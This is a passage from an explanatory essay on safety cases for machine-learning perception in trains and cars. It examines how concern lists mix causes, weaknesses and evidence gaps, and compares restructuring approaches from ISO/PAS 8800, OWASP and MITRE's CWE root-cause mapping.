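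*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a 2025 paper about the most capable general-purpose models, contains a checklist of possible objections to a safety case. In its example, the team adds "completeness claims" wherever a step depends on having identified all relevant cases. For the pedestrian detector, a reviewer could test the claim "these are all the ways in which a box can be wrong", but for the claim "these are all the concerns", the reviewer can only judge how hard the team searched.

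Other safety cases start from requirements instead of concerns. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, with the top claim that the pedestrian recognition component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it within the ODD. Dong and colleagues similarly replace "the system is acceptably safe" with "the system satisfies all its safety requirements". They add a separate claim that the requirements are complete, valid and well defined, which a team can support with a hazard analysis. This makes the completeness problem more manageable but doesn't remove it. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that the argument for SMIRK is huge even though its ODD is very restricted, and that it is still unclear whether the argument is complete.

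### How the train project shows that a concern is absent

The train project uses the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, a method from a 2024 paper by Schnitzer and colleagues. A team first selects the concerns that apply to its system, so it can drop the entry on synthetic data, for example, if it uses none. It then breaks each concern down into concrete goals, because it can measure performance in heavy fog but not robustness in general. For each goal, it writes verifiable requirements. Finally, it measures the system against these requirements and improves it until it meets them all, at which point the concern counts as absent.

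Their example is the network that marks the track in the train's camera images. They score it by the overlap between the predicted and the true track area, and work through three concerns. The table rewords their requirements. Its last column comments on the requirements and is not part of the method.

| Concern | What the team has to show | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | Labelling follows quality guidelines, and the annotators pass a test on them | The guidelines |
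| | A human inspector has reviewed more than *x*% of the labels | The labels that nobody reviewed |
| | Training on deliberately wrong labels changes the score by no more than a set amount | Kinds of error that the team did not imitate |
| | The team has corrected or removed labels that software flagged as suspicious | Errors so regular that they look normal |
| Synthetic data | Scores on real and synthetic images differ by no more than a set amount | Both scores, if they are equally poor |
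| | The network's internal activations are similar for real and synthetic images | The output for both |
| Lack of robustness | Experts accept the argument that attacks are not relevant | The argument, if somebody attacks anyway |
| | The score reaches a threshold in every condition derived from the ODD | Combinations of conditions, and conditions missing from the ODD |
| | The score reaches a threshold on images from a search for unknown weaknesses | Weaknesses that the search missed |

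Two of the requirements for labels concern the labelling process, and the one about inspectors measures how much they review. Suppose 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and inspectors review a random 20% and correct every mistake they see. The team has met a requirement to review more than 15%, but about 400 wrong labels remain.

Schnitzer and colleagues especially want to eliminate systematic errors, but their checks are weakest against these. In the pedestrian example, if the guidelines don't mention people behind parked cars, a well-trained annotator will leave them out and an inspector with the same guidelines will approve the result. The software check uses confident learning, which compares the given labels with a separate model's predictions. If that model was trained on equally faulty labels, the check may miss the errors.

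The train needs synthetic images because real images of dangerous situations, such as accidents, are scarce. If the detector's overlap score is 0.55 on real images and 0.56 on synthetic ones, the scores agree closely, but both may be far too low for a train. Schnitzer and colleagues recognise a different problem, that the result of this comparison depends heavily on the images chosen, so they also compare how strongly the network's neurons respond to each kind of image.

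For robustness, they cite an ISO definition that requires a system to maintain its performance "under any circumstances". No test could show this, so they narrow the concern. They leave out deliberate attacks because the project's risk analysis rated them extremely unlikely and because they doubt the benefit of testing against them. A carmaker could hardly exclude attacks as unlikely, since anyone can stick a patch on a stop sign. For natural disturbances, they derive six kinds of condition from the ODD: sensor noise, difficult lighting, problems such as dust on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes to the image.

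They admit that it is hard to claim these conditions are complete, so they add a search for others. The goal of the search is to show "no unknown weaknesses", which is strictly impossible, since a weakness that the search misses stays unknown. The requirement only sets a minimum score on the images from the search. Schnitzer and colleagues also state that they don't claim their example metrics are enough to show that the three concerns are absent.

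### What "absent" means

"Absent" means something different for each kind of concern. For label errors, it can mean that the engineers have corrected them, or that the remaining ones do little harm. A lack of robustness counts as absent when the score reaches a threshold, although the detector may still make errors in fog. For poor design choices, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that a set number of independent experts should approve the team's reasons, so "absent" means that they agree.

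Distributional shift can't be absent in any of these senses, because engineers can't stop the world from changing. Zeller and Schnitzer accept this for data drift (changes in the operating data) and require a monitor that detects such changes during operation. At best, the team can then claim that it would notice them. Even that is difficult, because the monitor must also detect a significant drop in the network's performance, and there are no correct answers on the track to compare with the network's output.

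The project argues that concept drift isn't relevant because the obstacles will not change significantly and "a human will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train". This is true of people, but not of what they wear, carry or ride. If a new kind of vehicle starts to use level crossings, the problem becomes one of data drift, which the project did not show to be under control.

Zeller and Schnitzer name suitable methods for 17 of the 22 concerns and dismiss concept drift as irrelevant. They could not demonstrate mitigation of the other four: synthetic data, unreliability in corner cases, uncertainty and data drift. By this count the project looks more than three-quarters finished, but the 17 include insufficient documentation, missing data understanding and lack of explainability. Three of the four open concerns are about whether good results in development will carry over to the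 track, and a safety case depends far more on that than on good documentation.

The different meanings also create a logical problem for the coverage argument:

1. If "under control" means that the system has met the requirements for a concern, the engineers can show this for each concern.
2. To conclude that the detector is safe, they need "under control" to mean that the concern can no longer contribute to an unacceptable number of missed pedestrians.
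3. Meeting the requirements does not guarantee this, as the table shows.
4. The argument therefore either has a premise that nobody has shown or changes the meaning of its key term halfway through.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* lists this mistake in its checklist as "equivocation". A team can avoid it by writing next to each entry what the team has shown, for instance "fewer than 2% of sampled labels are wrong" or "the car reports a change in the scenes it meets within a week". But these statements are so different that nobody would expect them to add up to "safe" without further argument.

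A pass or fail result also hides how certain the result is. A detector required to find at least 90% of people in fog passes if it finds 182 of 200, or 91%. With so few people in the test, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 87% to 95%. Thomas and Conrad (2025) write in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that many arguments in a safety case are not black and white, and that engineers should manage the uncertainty of each one explicitly.

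### Controlled one by one

Even if every concern were under control in a clear sense, their combinations might not be. The robustness requirement for the train has a separate threshold for each condition. Suppose the pedestrian detector has to find at least 90% of people in each condition, and it finds 93% in rain and 91% in the dark. It passes both tests but might find only 72% when it rains at night. Six conditions can form 57 combinations of two or more, and the requirements cover a combination only if the team lists it as a separate condition.

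Evidence about one concern can also depend on another concern. Schnitzer and colleagues simulate some weather and lighting conditions by altering real photographs, and note that the team has to justify the assumption that these images resemble real ones. This is the concern about synthetic data, which the train project could not show to be under control. Zeller and Schnitzer nevertheless count lack of robustness among the concerns they know how to deal with. If their robustness tests used altered photographs, the results depend on an assumption that the project could not support.

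A third difficulty is adding up the remaining misses. Suppose ten entries each have a requirement that allows the detector to miss an extra 0.5% of pedestrians. If the entries are separate causes that affect different people, the total could reach 5%. If they are ten descriptions of the same misses, the total is 0.5%. In a mixed list, some entries are causes of others, so the total is somewhere in between, and the list alone is not enough to determine where. According to Thomas and Conrad, the train project considers a 1% probability of failure on demand an appropriate target. With a target like that, the same ten results could mean a clear success or a clear failure.

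Even the argument for a single concern can have gaps. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) studied one known weakness, imprecise boxes around pedestrians, and one countermeasure, a processing step that corrects the boxes conservatively. When they translated their safety argument into formal logic and checked it with theorem-proving software, they found that claims were missing from it.

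### Closing every route

Whether a list covers everything depends on how its entries are connected. The following example is an invented illustration, much simpler than any real detector, in which only three routes lead to missed pedestrians:

- unrepresentative data → poor generalisation → missed pedestrians
- distributional shift → poor generalisation → missed pedestrians
- label errors → brittleness → missed pedestrians

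Shift leaves the network unchanged, so its arrow means only that the detector no longer copes with the streets as they have become.

A list closes a route if it contains at least one entry on it, because engineers are then working on at least one step of that route. A closed route can still let some misses through. Fault tree analysts have a stricter concept, the path set, which is a group of basic events whose absence guarantees that the top event won't happen. To compare lists, suppose that without any measures the detector misses 60 of every 10,000 pedestrians because of unrepresentative data, 40 because of shift and 50 because of label errors. Suppose also that engineers can prevent 90% of the misses that pass through an entry they control, except for shift, where they can prevent only half.

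| List | Kind of entry | Open route | Misses left per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, brittleness | Mixed | Shift | 51 |
| Unrepresentative data, label errors | Causes only | Shift | 51 |
| Poor generalisation, brittleness | Weaknesses only | None | 15 |
| Unrepresentative data, shift, brittleness | Mixed | None | 31 |
| Unrepresentative data, shift, label errors | Causes only | None | 31 |

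The list of unrepresentative data and brittleness is the most misleading. It omits shift, which causes 40 of the 51 remaining misses and which nobody is working on. Because the list has one entry about the data and one about the network, it looks balanced, and a reader may assume that good data have taken care of generalisation. Mixing alone doesn't cause the gap. A list made up only of causes can leave the same route open, and the list of unrepresentative data, shift and brittleness closes every route although it mixes two levels.

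Engineers therefore have to judge coverage by tracing how causes lead to weaknesses and weaknesses to failures, not by checking whether a list is uniform. A uniform list does make the tracing easier. If a team lists only weaknesses, it can check whether every missed pedestrian involves at least one of them. If it lists only causes, it can check whether any weakness has a cause that is missing from the list. With a mixed list, it has to know which causes each weakness already accounts for, so it needs a record of the causal links as well as the entries.

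Listing only the last step before the harm doesn't help, even though every route to the harm passes through it. If the only entry is "missed pedestrians", showing that it is under control is the same as showing that the detector is safe. Listing weaknesses, such as poor generalisation, is a compromise. Controlling poor generalisation deals with both data gaps and shift, but only if the measure works equally well against both. Adding training images doesn't, but comparing the detector's boxes with radar might.

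Two limits of the example matter more for real detectors. First, engineers can only trace routes they know. If the car's computer is sometimes too slow, so boxes arrive late for another 30 pedestrians in 10,000, every list in the table has an open route, and the best list leaves 45 misses instead of 15. Second, controls are imperfect. With every known route closed, between 15 and 31 misses remain, and the manufacturer can't determine from the diagram whether that is few enough.

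### The list as one part of a safety case

Schnitzer and colleagues could fairly reply that they never meant the list to be the whole argument. They write that addressing the concerns doesn't give an estimate of the probability of harm, and they treat their method as one part of a safety case. Thomas and Conrad describe the train project's wider strategy, which also relies on suitable development processes, redundancy in the system, an understanding of what causes its behaviour, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring during operation.

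Burton explains in more detail how the parts could fit together. He starts from a contract, which states what the output has to satisfy whenever the situation meets certain assumptions. The measured failure rate is

λ = *F* / *N*

where *N* is the number of tested inputs that meet the assumptions and *F* is the number of those for which the output breaks the contract. The system meets its acceptance criterion if 1 − λ is high enough. The other kinds of evidence concern weaknesses of the model, measures during operation and measures during design. Burton holds that none of the four kinds would typically be enough alone.

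Measuring the failure rate doesn't require a complete list of concerns. If the detector misses people because its boxes arrive late, those misses count toward the rate even if nobody has thought of slow computing as a concern. Misses caused by combinations such as rain at night also count, as long as those combinations occur in the test. This answers much of the objection about unknown routes to failure.

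But Burton points out that engineers can never describe the distribution of inputs in the ODD perfectly, so every measured rate is an approximation. In a test with 10,000 randomly chosen pedestrians, a problem that affects one person in 100 will show up about 100 times, but one that affects one in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing at all. A list helps with rare problems because engineers can stage scenes to test for the ones it includes. A problem that is both rare and missing from the list is likely to be missed by both the random test and the staged scenes. Burton calls the step from the evidence to real performance a "leap of faith" that engineers should make as small as possible.

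In this scheme, a mixed list does less damage, but the team still has to work out where each entry belongs. Brittleness is a property of the model, so it gets a target value. Leakage and wrong test labels have no such value, but they make the measured failure rate less credible. Shift limits how long the rate remains valid after release. Unreliable confidence reduces the share of errors that checks during operation can catch. If the team gives all of these entries the same kind of target, it loses track of these different roles.

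Burton also requires an argument that each measured property is related to failures that matter for safety. Dong and colleagues give an extreme example of what can happen without one. A classifier that labels every image "dog" is useless but perfectly robust, because no disturbance changes its answer. A team that defines robustness only as stable output could show that such a network does not suffer from "lack of robustness".

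More recent work has not settled how to relate an AI component's error rate to the risk of the whole vehicle. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already broken the acceptable risk for the vehicle down into target error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that this hasn't been done for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions but can ask the driver to take over. Without such a target, a team can't decide whether 15 misses in 10,000 are acceptable, even if it has covered every concern on its list.

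Process-based methods leave a similar gap. The best known is AMLAS, a set of steps and argument patterns for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, which the SMIRK safety case follows. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) argues that AMLAS deals mainly with development and doesn't fully explain how its arguments fit into the safety case for the whole system. Schnitzer and colleagues argue that it stays generic because it doesn't start from known weaknesses of AI. A list of concerns can provide that starting point, which is a good reason to use one within a process like AMLAS rather than in place of it.

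Other researchers look directly for holes in an argument. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), a paper about cars that use a single model for vision, language and driving actions, mentions work that uses language models to generate possible defeaters, which are deficits that would undermine a safety case. A useful defeater for the coverage argument would be a way that a pedestrian could go undetected without any of the listed entries being involved. Finding one would refute the claim of coverage, but failing to find one would not prove that the list is complete.

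Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that safety cases for AI need continual updating, because developers discover what a system can do only after training it, and its risks change with use. They are writing about general-purpose AI systems, but the point also applies to a pedestrian detector on a changing street. The claim that all concerns are covered would need a date, and the team would have to renew it after each retraining and whenever field data reveal a new route.

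The train project ended without a complete safety case. TÜV NORD, an inspection company that evaluated the project's example safety case, reports that the project's technical system does not yet meet functional requirements. Burton expects that for many applications, engineers won't be able to make a convincing safety argument unless they lower their expectations, for example by restricting the situations in which the system operates or accepting that it will sometimes be unavailable.

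## Keeping a mixed list or restructuring it

A list of concerns can't support a whole safety case by itself, but engineers also use lists to find problems. Mixing causes, weaknesses and flaws in the evidence may help with that.

### The case for a mixed list

In the earlier example, the detector missed most wheelchair users, and five entries of the revised Bosch list applied to the problem. Suppose each entry has a 30% chance of making the engineer who handles it think of wheelchairs. A list with one entry for the problem would give a 30% chance of finding it. Five entries, handled by five engineers who think independently, would raise the chance to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The overlap that spoils a fault tree therefore helps in a search. It helps much less if one person fills in all five rows in one sitting, because someone who didn't think of wheelchairs in the first row probably won't in the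 fifth.

Safety engineers used ready-made lists of hazards as prompts long before deep learning. Schnitzer and colleagues took the idea for their list from preliminary hazard analysis, which starts from such a list, and from the European machinery directive, which has an annex of hazards for the whole sector.

A mixed list can include problems whose causes nobody knows. Engineers can measure brittleness, but researchers disagree about what causes it, so a list of established causes would have to leave it out. If a committee had guessed at the cause and replaced "brittleness" with "texture bias" when that explanation was new, it would now have to defend the entry against the experiments of Burgert and colleagues.

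Sorting the list can also do harm. A team might decide that distributional shift is only a triggering condition and delete it from the list of causes. If nobody keeps a list of triggering conditions, nobody is then responsible for new inputs such as electric scooters. In an unsorted list, the entry would remain and somebody would have to address it.

Abrecht and colleagues defend their list on other grounds. They say it gives different kinds of engineers a shared vocabulary and that projects can reuse it. The case study by Schnitzer and colleagues offers some support for reuse. They collected their entries partly from work on driving and healthcare, then applied them to a network that detects a dangerous kind of fault in power grids. They could rule out discriminative bias immediately because the network's only inputs are voltage and current. Data drift still applied because temperature and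 humidity vary between grids and affect the measurements.

This is weak evidence, however. The researchers simulated the process by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert for four hours in total, and they reported results for only four of the 24 entries. They didn't check what the experts would have found without the list. The paper's claim that the case study showed the framework to be effective is too strong.

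### The case against it

A team that treats the entries in a mixed list as parallel will give incomprehensibility a meaningless risk rating, and it may overrate a backup a hundredfold by counting one shift twice. These errors follow from the structure of the list, so no experiment is needed to confirm them. But how often teams make them is an empirical question, and a team that uses the entries only as prompts makes neither error.

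People also use the shared terms in different senses. The Bosch engineers use "brittleness" for the source of an insufficiency, while Burton uses "lack of robustness" for the insufficiency itself. Two departments can therefore agree that robustness is under control when one means that the training data contain enough fog and the other means that the detector finds enough people in fog.

Overlap also creates extra work. Schnitzer and colleagues' process requires a team to document and justify every decision to include or exclude an entry. If five entries lead to the same problem with wheelchairs, the team has to write it up five times.

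### Where each scheme puts four entries

The available restructurings differ in how they separate shift, brittleness, confidence and interpretability, the four entries in the first Bosch list that are different kinds of thing. Two of the restructurings come from surveys that cover more than cars. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), from a German institute for occupational safety, lists only things that create risk. Mohseni and colleagues sort the errors of machine-learning models by type and discuss engineering obstacles, such as a lack of transparency, separately.

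| Scheme | Shift | Brittleness | Confidence | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin (Abrecht and colleagues) | Open world, or data for domain mismatch | Network | Network | Network |
| Stage, mode and level (Schnitzer and colleagues) | Monitoring, technical, AI system | Modelling, technical, AI system | Modelling, technical, AI system | Modelling, socio-technical, AI system |
| Missing properties (Sämann and colleagues) | No entry of its own | Lack of robustness | Example of implausible output | Lack of explainability |
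| Risk sources (*Sources of Risk of AI Systems*) | Closest to "complex environment" | Result of the sources | Means of control | Source |
| Error types (Mohseni and colleagues) | Distributional error | Adversarial error, for attacks | Obstacle to run-time monitoring | Obstacle to tracing requirements |
| One column per role (Burton) | Cause | Insufficiency | Insufficiency | Outside the table |

Grouping the concerns by origin only separates distribution shift from brittleness, confidence and interpretability. This helps a company find the right department, but the last three need different kinds of work even when the same department does all of it.

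Schnitzer and colleagues intend their three axes to settle when, how and where a team should act. The first axis gives the stage of the life cycle, from scoping through data preparation, modelling and evaluation to monitoring. The second, the mode, determines the method. For a technical entry such as overfitting, engineers can set a metric and a threshold. For a procedural entry such as poor design choices, a developer writes down the reasons for the choices and a second person reviews them. Socio-technical entries such as privacy need human judgement about social values alongside any metric. The third axis, the level, separates the AI software from the wider application, which shows whether the developers can act alone or need domain experts.

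None of the axes records a concern's causal role. Lack of robustness and "uncertainty concerns" get the same codes, although the first affects which boxes the detector draws and the second affects only the scores beside them. "Inappropriate data splitting" and "choice of untrustworthy data source" also share a code, although bad splitting inflates the test score and a bad data source can damage the network.

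The stage can also mislead. At each stage, a team is supposed to select the entries that can occur there, but data drift has only the code for monitoring, so a team that follows the codes literally would not look at drift until after release. In their own case study, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest dealing with foreseeable shifts earlier, for example by retraining the network on data from a new location. The mode is the most useful of the three axes because a team can tell from it not to expect a single number to show whether a network is explainable enough.

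### Lists with a single role

*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* shows both the appeal and the weakness of a list whose entries all play the same role. It treats safety as the result of reliability and robustness, and robustness as the result of factors such as the complexity of the environment. It lists confidence among the means of control, because a robot that detects an uncertain prediction can move its arm to a safe position and call a person.

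The institute's researchers compared their sources with published quality measures, draft regulations and standards, and found the technical sources complete. They then checked whether a risk assessment based on the list would have covered the defects that investigators had found in several fatal accidents. It would have missed some because the list, though uniform, had no entry for hardware, a gap that the comparison with other documents hadn't revealed. A team could test a mixed list against accidents in the same way.

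The error types of Mohseni and colleagues are easier to check for completeness, but designers can't tell from them which remedy to use. Their survey also suggests that interpretability isn't purely a matter of evidence. They report that designers mainly use interpretability methods to improve a network's structure and training, and seldom to support a safety assessment. Where designers work this way, a lack of interpretability affects the next version of the detector through their decisions.

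### Drawing the causes as a network

Engineers can also record the causal links as arrows in a Bayesian network. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. For the pedestrian detector, the smallest useful diagram has one arrow, from the time of day to whether the detector misses a person. The table for time of day contains the share of pedestrians who are out at night, which in the earlier example was 10% in summer and 30% in winter. The table for misses contains the miss rates, 2% by day and 10% at night.

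The four entries now look quite different from one another:

- *Shift* changes the first table, from 10% to 30%, and leaves the miss rates alone.
- *The weakness at night* is the figure of 10% in the second table. Retraining changes it. Brittleness to fog or blur would be another such figure, once the diagram has a variable for the weather.
- *Confidence* becomes a variable of its own, between the box and the decision to check the radar.
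- *Interpretability* has no place in the diagram, but it affects how well the engineers know the arrows and the numbers.

Engineers can also calculate what share of the missed people were out at night. In summer, it is 0.1 × 10% / 2.8%, or 36%. In winter, it is 68%. An analyst who reads only winter reports could wrongly conclude that the detector has become worse in the dark, when the share is higher only because more of the people on the streets in winter are out in the dark.

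The diagram can include a weakness with an unknown cause, because a variable doesn't need an arrow leading into it. The main difficulty is the number of probabilities. An effect with *k* yes-or-no causes needs 2ᵏ of them, so "missed pedestrian" would need 16,384 if all fourteen Bosch concerns pointed directly at it. Expert judgement can replace some measurements, but no expert can judge thousands of combinations.

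The usual shortcut, noisy-OR, assumes that each cause acts independently, which reduces the task to about one number per cause. The earlier detector finds 93% of people in rain and 91% in the dark, so noisy-OR predicts that it will find 0.93 × 0.91, or about 85%, on a rainy night. In the example, the detector found only 72%. A team should therefore draw a small diagram for a few dangerous failures and measure the important combinations.

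### The separation in ISO/PAS 8800

The 2024 standard on AI in road vehicles partly separates concerns by role. Its contents list has a clause on the cause-and-effect chain that includes "root cause classes" and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. Safety-related properties and development measures each have an annex, and the categories of evidence come under assurance arguments. A team that follows this structure would find it hard to list a bad metric and a gap in the data as the same kind of item.

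A restructured list may still mix causes, symptoms and desired properties within its categories. ISO writes that the standard adapts the safety-property framework of the older report ISO/IEC TR 5469 to road vehicles. Pavlitska and colleagues report that this framework counts domain shift as a property for camera perception, alongside robustness and confidence. But domain shift is not a property of a network in the way that robustness is.

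ISO also considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for every application, so each manufacturer has to build its own argument and sort its own concerns. ISO/TS 5083, the related specification for automated driving systems, has an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems. Its users will therefore also have to sort their own concerns into ISO/PAS 8800's categories.

### When "Sensitive Data Exposure" became "Cryptographic Failures"

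Software security has already tried to restructure a mixed list. OWASP, a non-profit organisation, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks for web applications and revises it every few years. One category, "Sensitive Data Exposure", covered cases such as stolen card numbers. In the 2021 edition, OWASP renamed it "Cryptographic Failures". According to OWASP's *A02 2021 Cryptographic Failures* (2021), the old name was "more of a broad symptom rather than a root cause". The new category covers weaknesses that developers can search for in the code, such as passwords written into the program and outdated encryption algorithms.

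The new name didn't remove the overlap. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a database encrypts card numbers but decrypts them automatically on retrieval. An attacker can then read the numbers in plain text through SQL injection, which inserts commands into a database query. Injection is a separate category on the same list. A company that wants to know whether its customers' data can leak must now look under several headings.

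The next edition, OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), kept the new name and moved the category from second place to fourth. It acknowledges that the list "has been a mix of symptom and root cause" and prefers root causes where possible, because they are more useful for finding and fixing problems. It also concedes that ten categories with no overlap are practically impossible. The editors spent several months grouping the weaknesses and write that they could have continued.

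Even this edition isn't purely a list of causes. Its ninth entry, "Security Logging & Alerting Failures", covers websites whose owners don't learn about an attack. This resembles an evidence defect, since a missing alarm doesn't let the attacker in. OWASP expects test data to always understate the category, and included it because practitioners voted for it in a survey. A strict causes-only rule would have removed an entry that practitioners wanted to keep.

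Whether the renaming made websites safer is unknown. On average, 4.49% of tested applications had a weakness from the category in the 2021 edition and 3.80% in the 2025 edition. But the category grew from 29 to 32 types of weakness, and the whole data set from almost 400 to 589, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

The restructuring also had a drawback. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), an article by a security consultancy, complains that the categories "have only gotten broader and less concrete", with half of them now covering more than 30 types of weakness. Categories based on causes can be as hard to act on as those based on symptoms if they are too broad.

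### How MITRE manages a mixed catalogue

MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a much longer catalogue with over 900 entries. OWASP notes that the CWE also mixes symptoms and root causes. Software companies and analysts use it to record the weakness behind each published vulnerability.

MITRE has kept its mixed list of weaknesses and added instructions for using it. In MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance*, each entry has a label, from "allowed" to "prohibited", showing whether analysts may use it as a root cause. Links between entries show which weaknesses can precede or follow others. Analysts should choose specific entries over abstract ones, and never a category, which is a collection of similar weaknesses. MITRE also groups the same entries differently for software developers, hardware designers and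 researchers, so they don't have to agree on a single order.

Under the guidance, analysts split a description into a weakness, a prerequisite and an impact, and only the weakness counts as a root cause. In its example, a program lets users open records without checking their rights (the weakness), an attacker needs no account (the prerequisite), and the attacker can read sensitive data (the impact). The same split works for the pedestrian detector. It performs poorly at dusk (the weakness), a man is wearing a dark coat (the prerequisite), and the detector draws no box around him (the impact).

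Loss of confidentiality shows why it matters to separate causes from results. MITRE warns that analysts overuse the entry for exposed information, because dozens of weaknesses can expose it, from careless file permissions to a program that reads beyond the memory it should use.

Analysts have found this difficult. In March 2024, MITRE admitted that the industry was not mapping root causes accurately at scale. In Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns* (2026), Alec Summers, who leads the CWE programme, reported that more vendors were supplying mappings for their own products and that the 2025 data contained fewer overly abstract entries.

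Part of that change may come from the way MITRE counts. Until 2025, it converted all mappings to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses for its annual ranking, which replaced specific entries with more general ones. According to MITRE's *2025 key insights* (2025), ending this practice may explain most of the sharp falls in that year's ranking. In any case, the progress is in how precise the records are. Summers argues that removing a class of weaknesses prevents many later vulnerabilities, but he gives no figures for how many vulnerabilities better mapping has prevented.

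Summers told Help Net Security that inexperienced analysts still make the most common mistake, inferring the weakness from the outcome, and that language models sometimes do the same, much faster. People also disagree about basic terms, including "authentication" and "memory leak". The *CWE Root Cause Mapping Benchmark* project planned to publish a reference set of correct mappings in early 2026 so that developers could compare their tools.

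Perception engineers would probably find the task harder, because no single line of code explains the detector's weakness at dusk, and the cause may be a recording schedule from three years earlier. OWASP could rename its category after a cause because security experts already knew how data leaks, but nobody could rename brittleness with the same confidence.

### What each option costs

| Option | Main cost | Use it suits |
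|---|---|---|
| Unsorted mixed list | Engineers can't rate, add up or tick off the entries | First search for problems, training of new staff |
| Grouping by origin | Some entries need two departments | Choosing who works on what |
| Stage, mode and level | Repeated reviews with written reasons, and no causal order | Planning reviews and audits |
| List with one role | Problems of every other kind need a list of their own | Checking one step for gaps, such as all the ways a box can be wrong |
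| One column per role | Somebody has to find or assume a cause for every row | Hazard analysis |
| Causal graph | Agreement on the arrows and many measured probabilities | A few severe failures with shared causes |

These options can be combined. A carmaker could use the fourteen Bosch entries to search for problems and add MITRE's labels and links to them. "Incomprehensibility" would be labelled "do not rate; revise the detection scores". "Brittleness" would link back to training data and design choices, and the team would have to name a disturbance, such as fog or a printed patch, before rating it. "Distributional shift" would link to every weakness that it exposes more often. The team would then enter each problem it finds in a worksheet with one column per role, where an unknown cause can stay marked as unknown.

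A team could probably draft labels for the fourteen entries in a few days, but it would have to expect disputes. MITRE advises analysts to check a mapping with a colleague who has slightly different skills and experience. For the detector, a data engineer and a test engineer could label the entries separately and then compare. If they disagree about an entry, as they probably would about labelling quality, it usually contains two problems and needs two rows.
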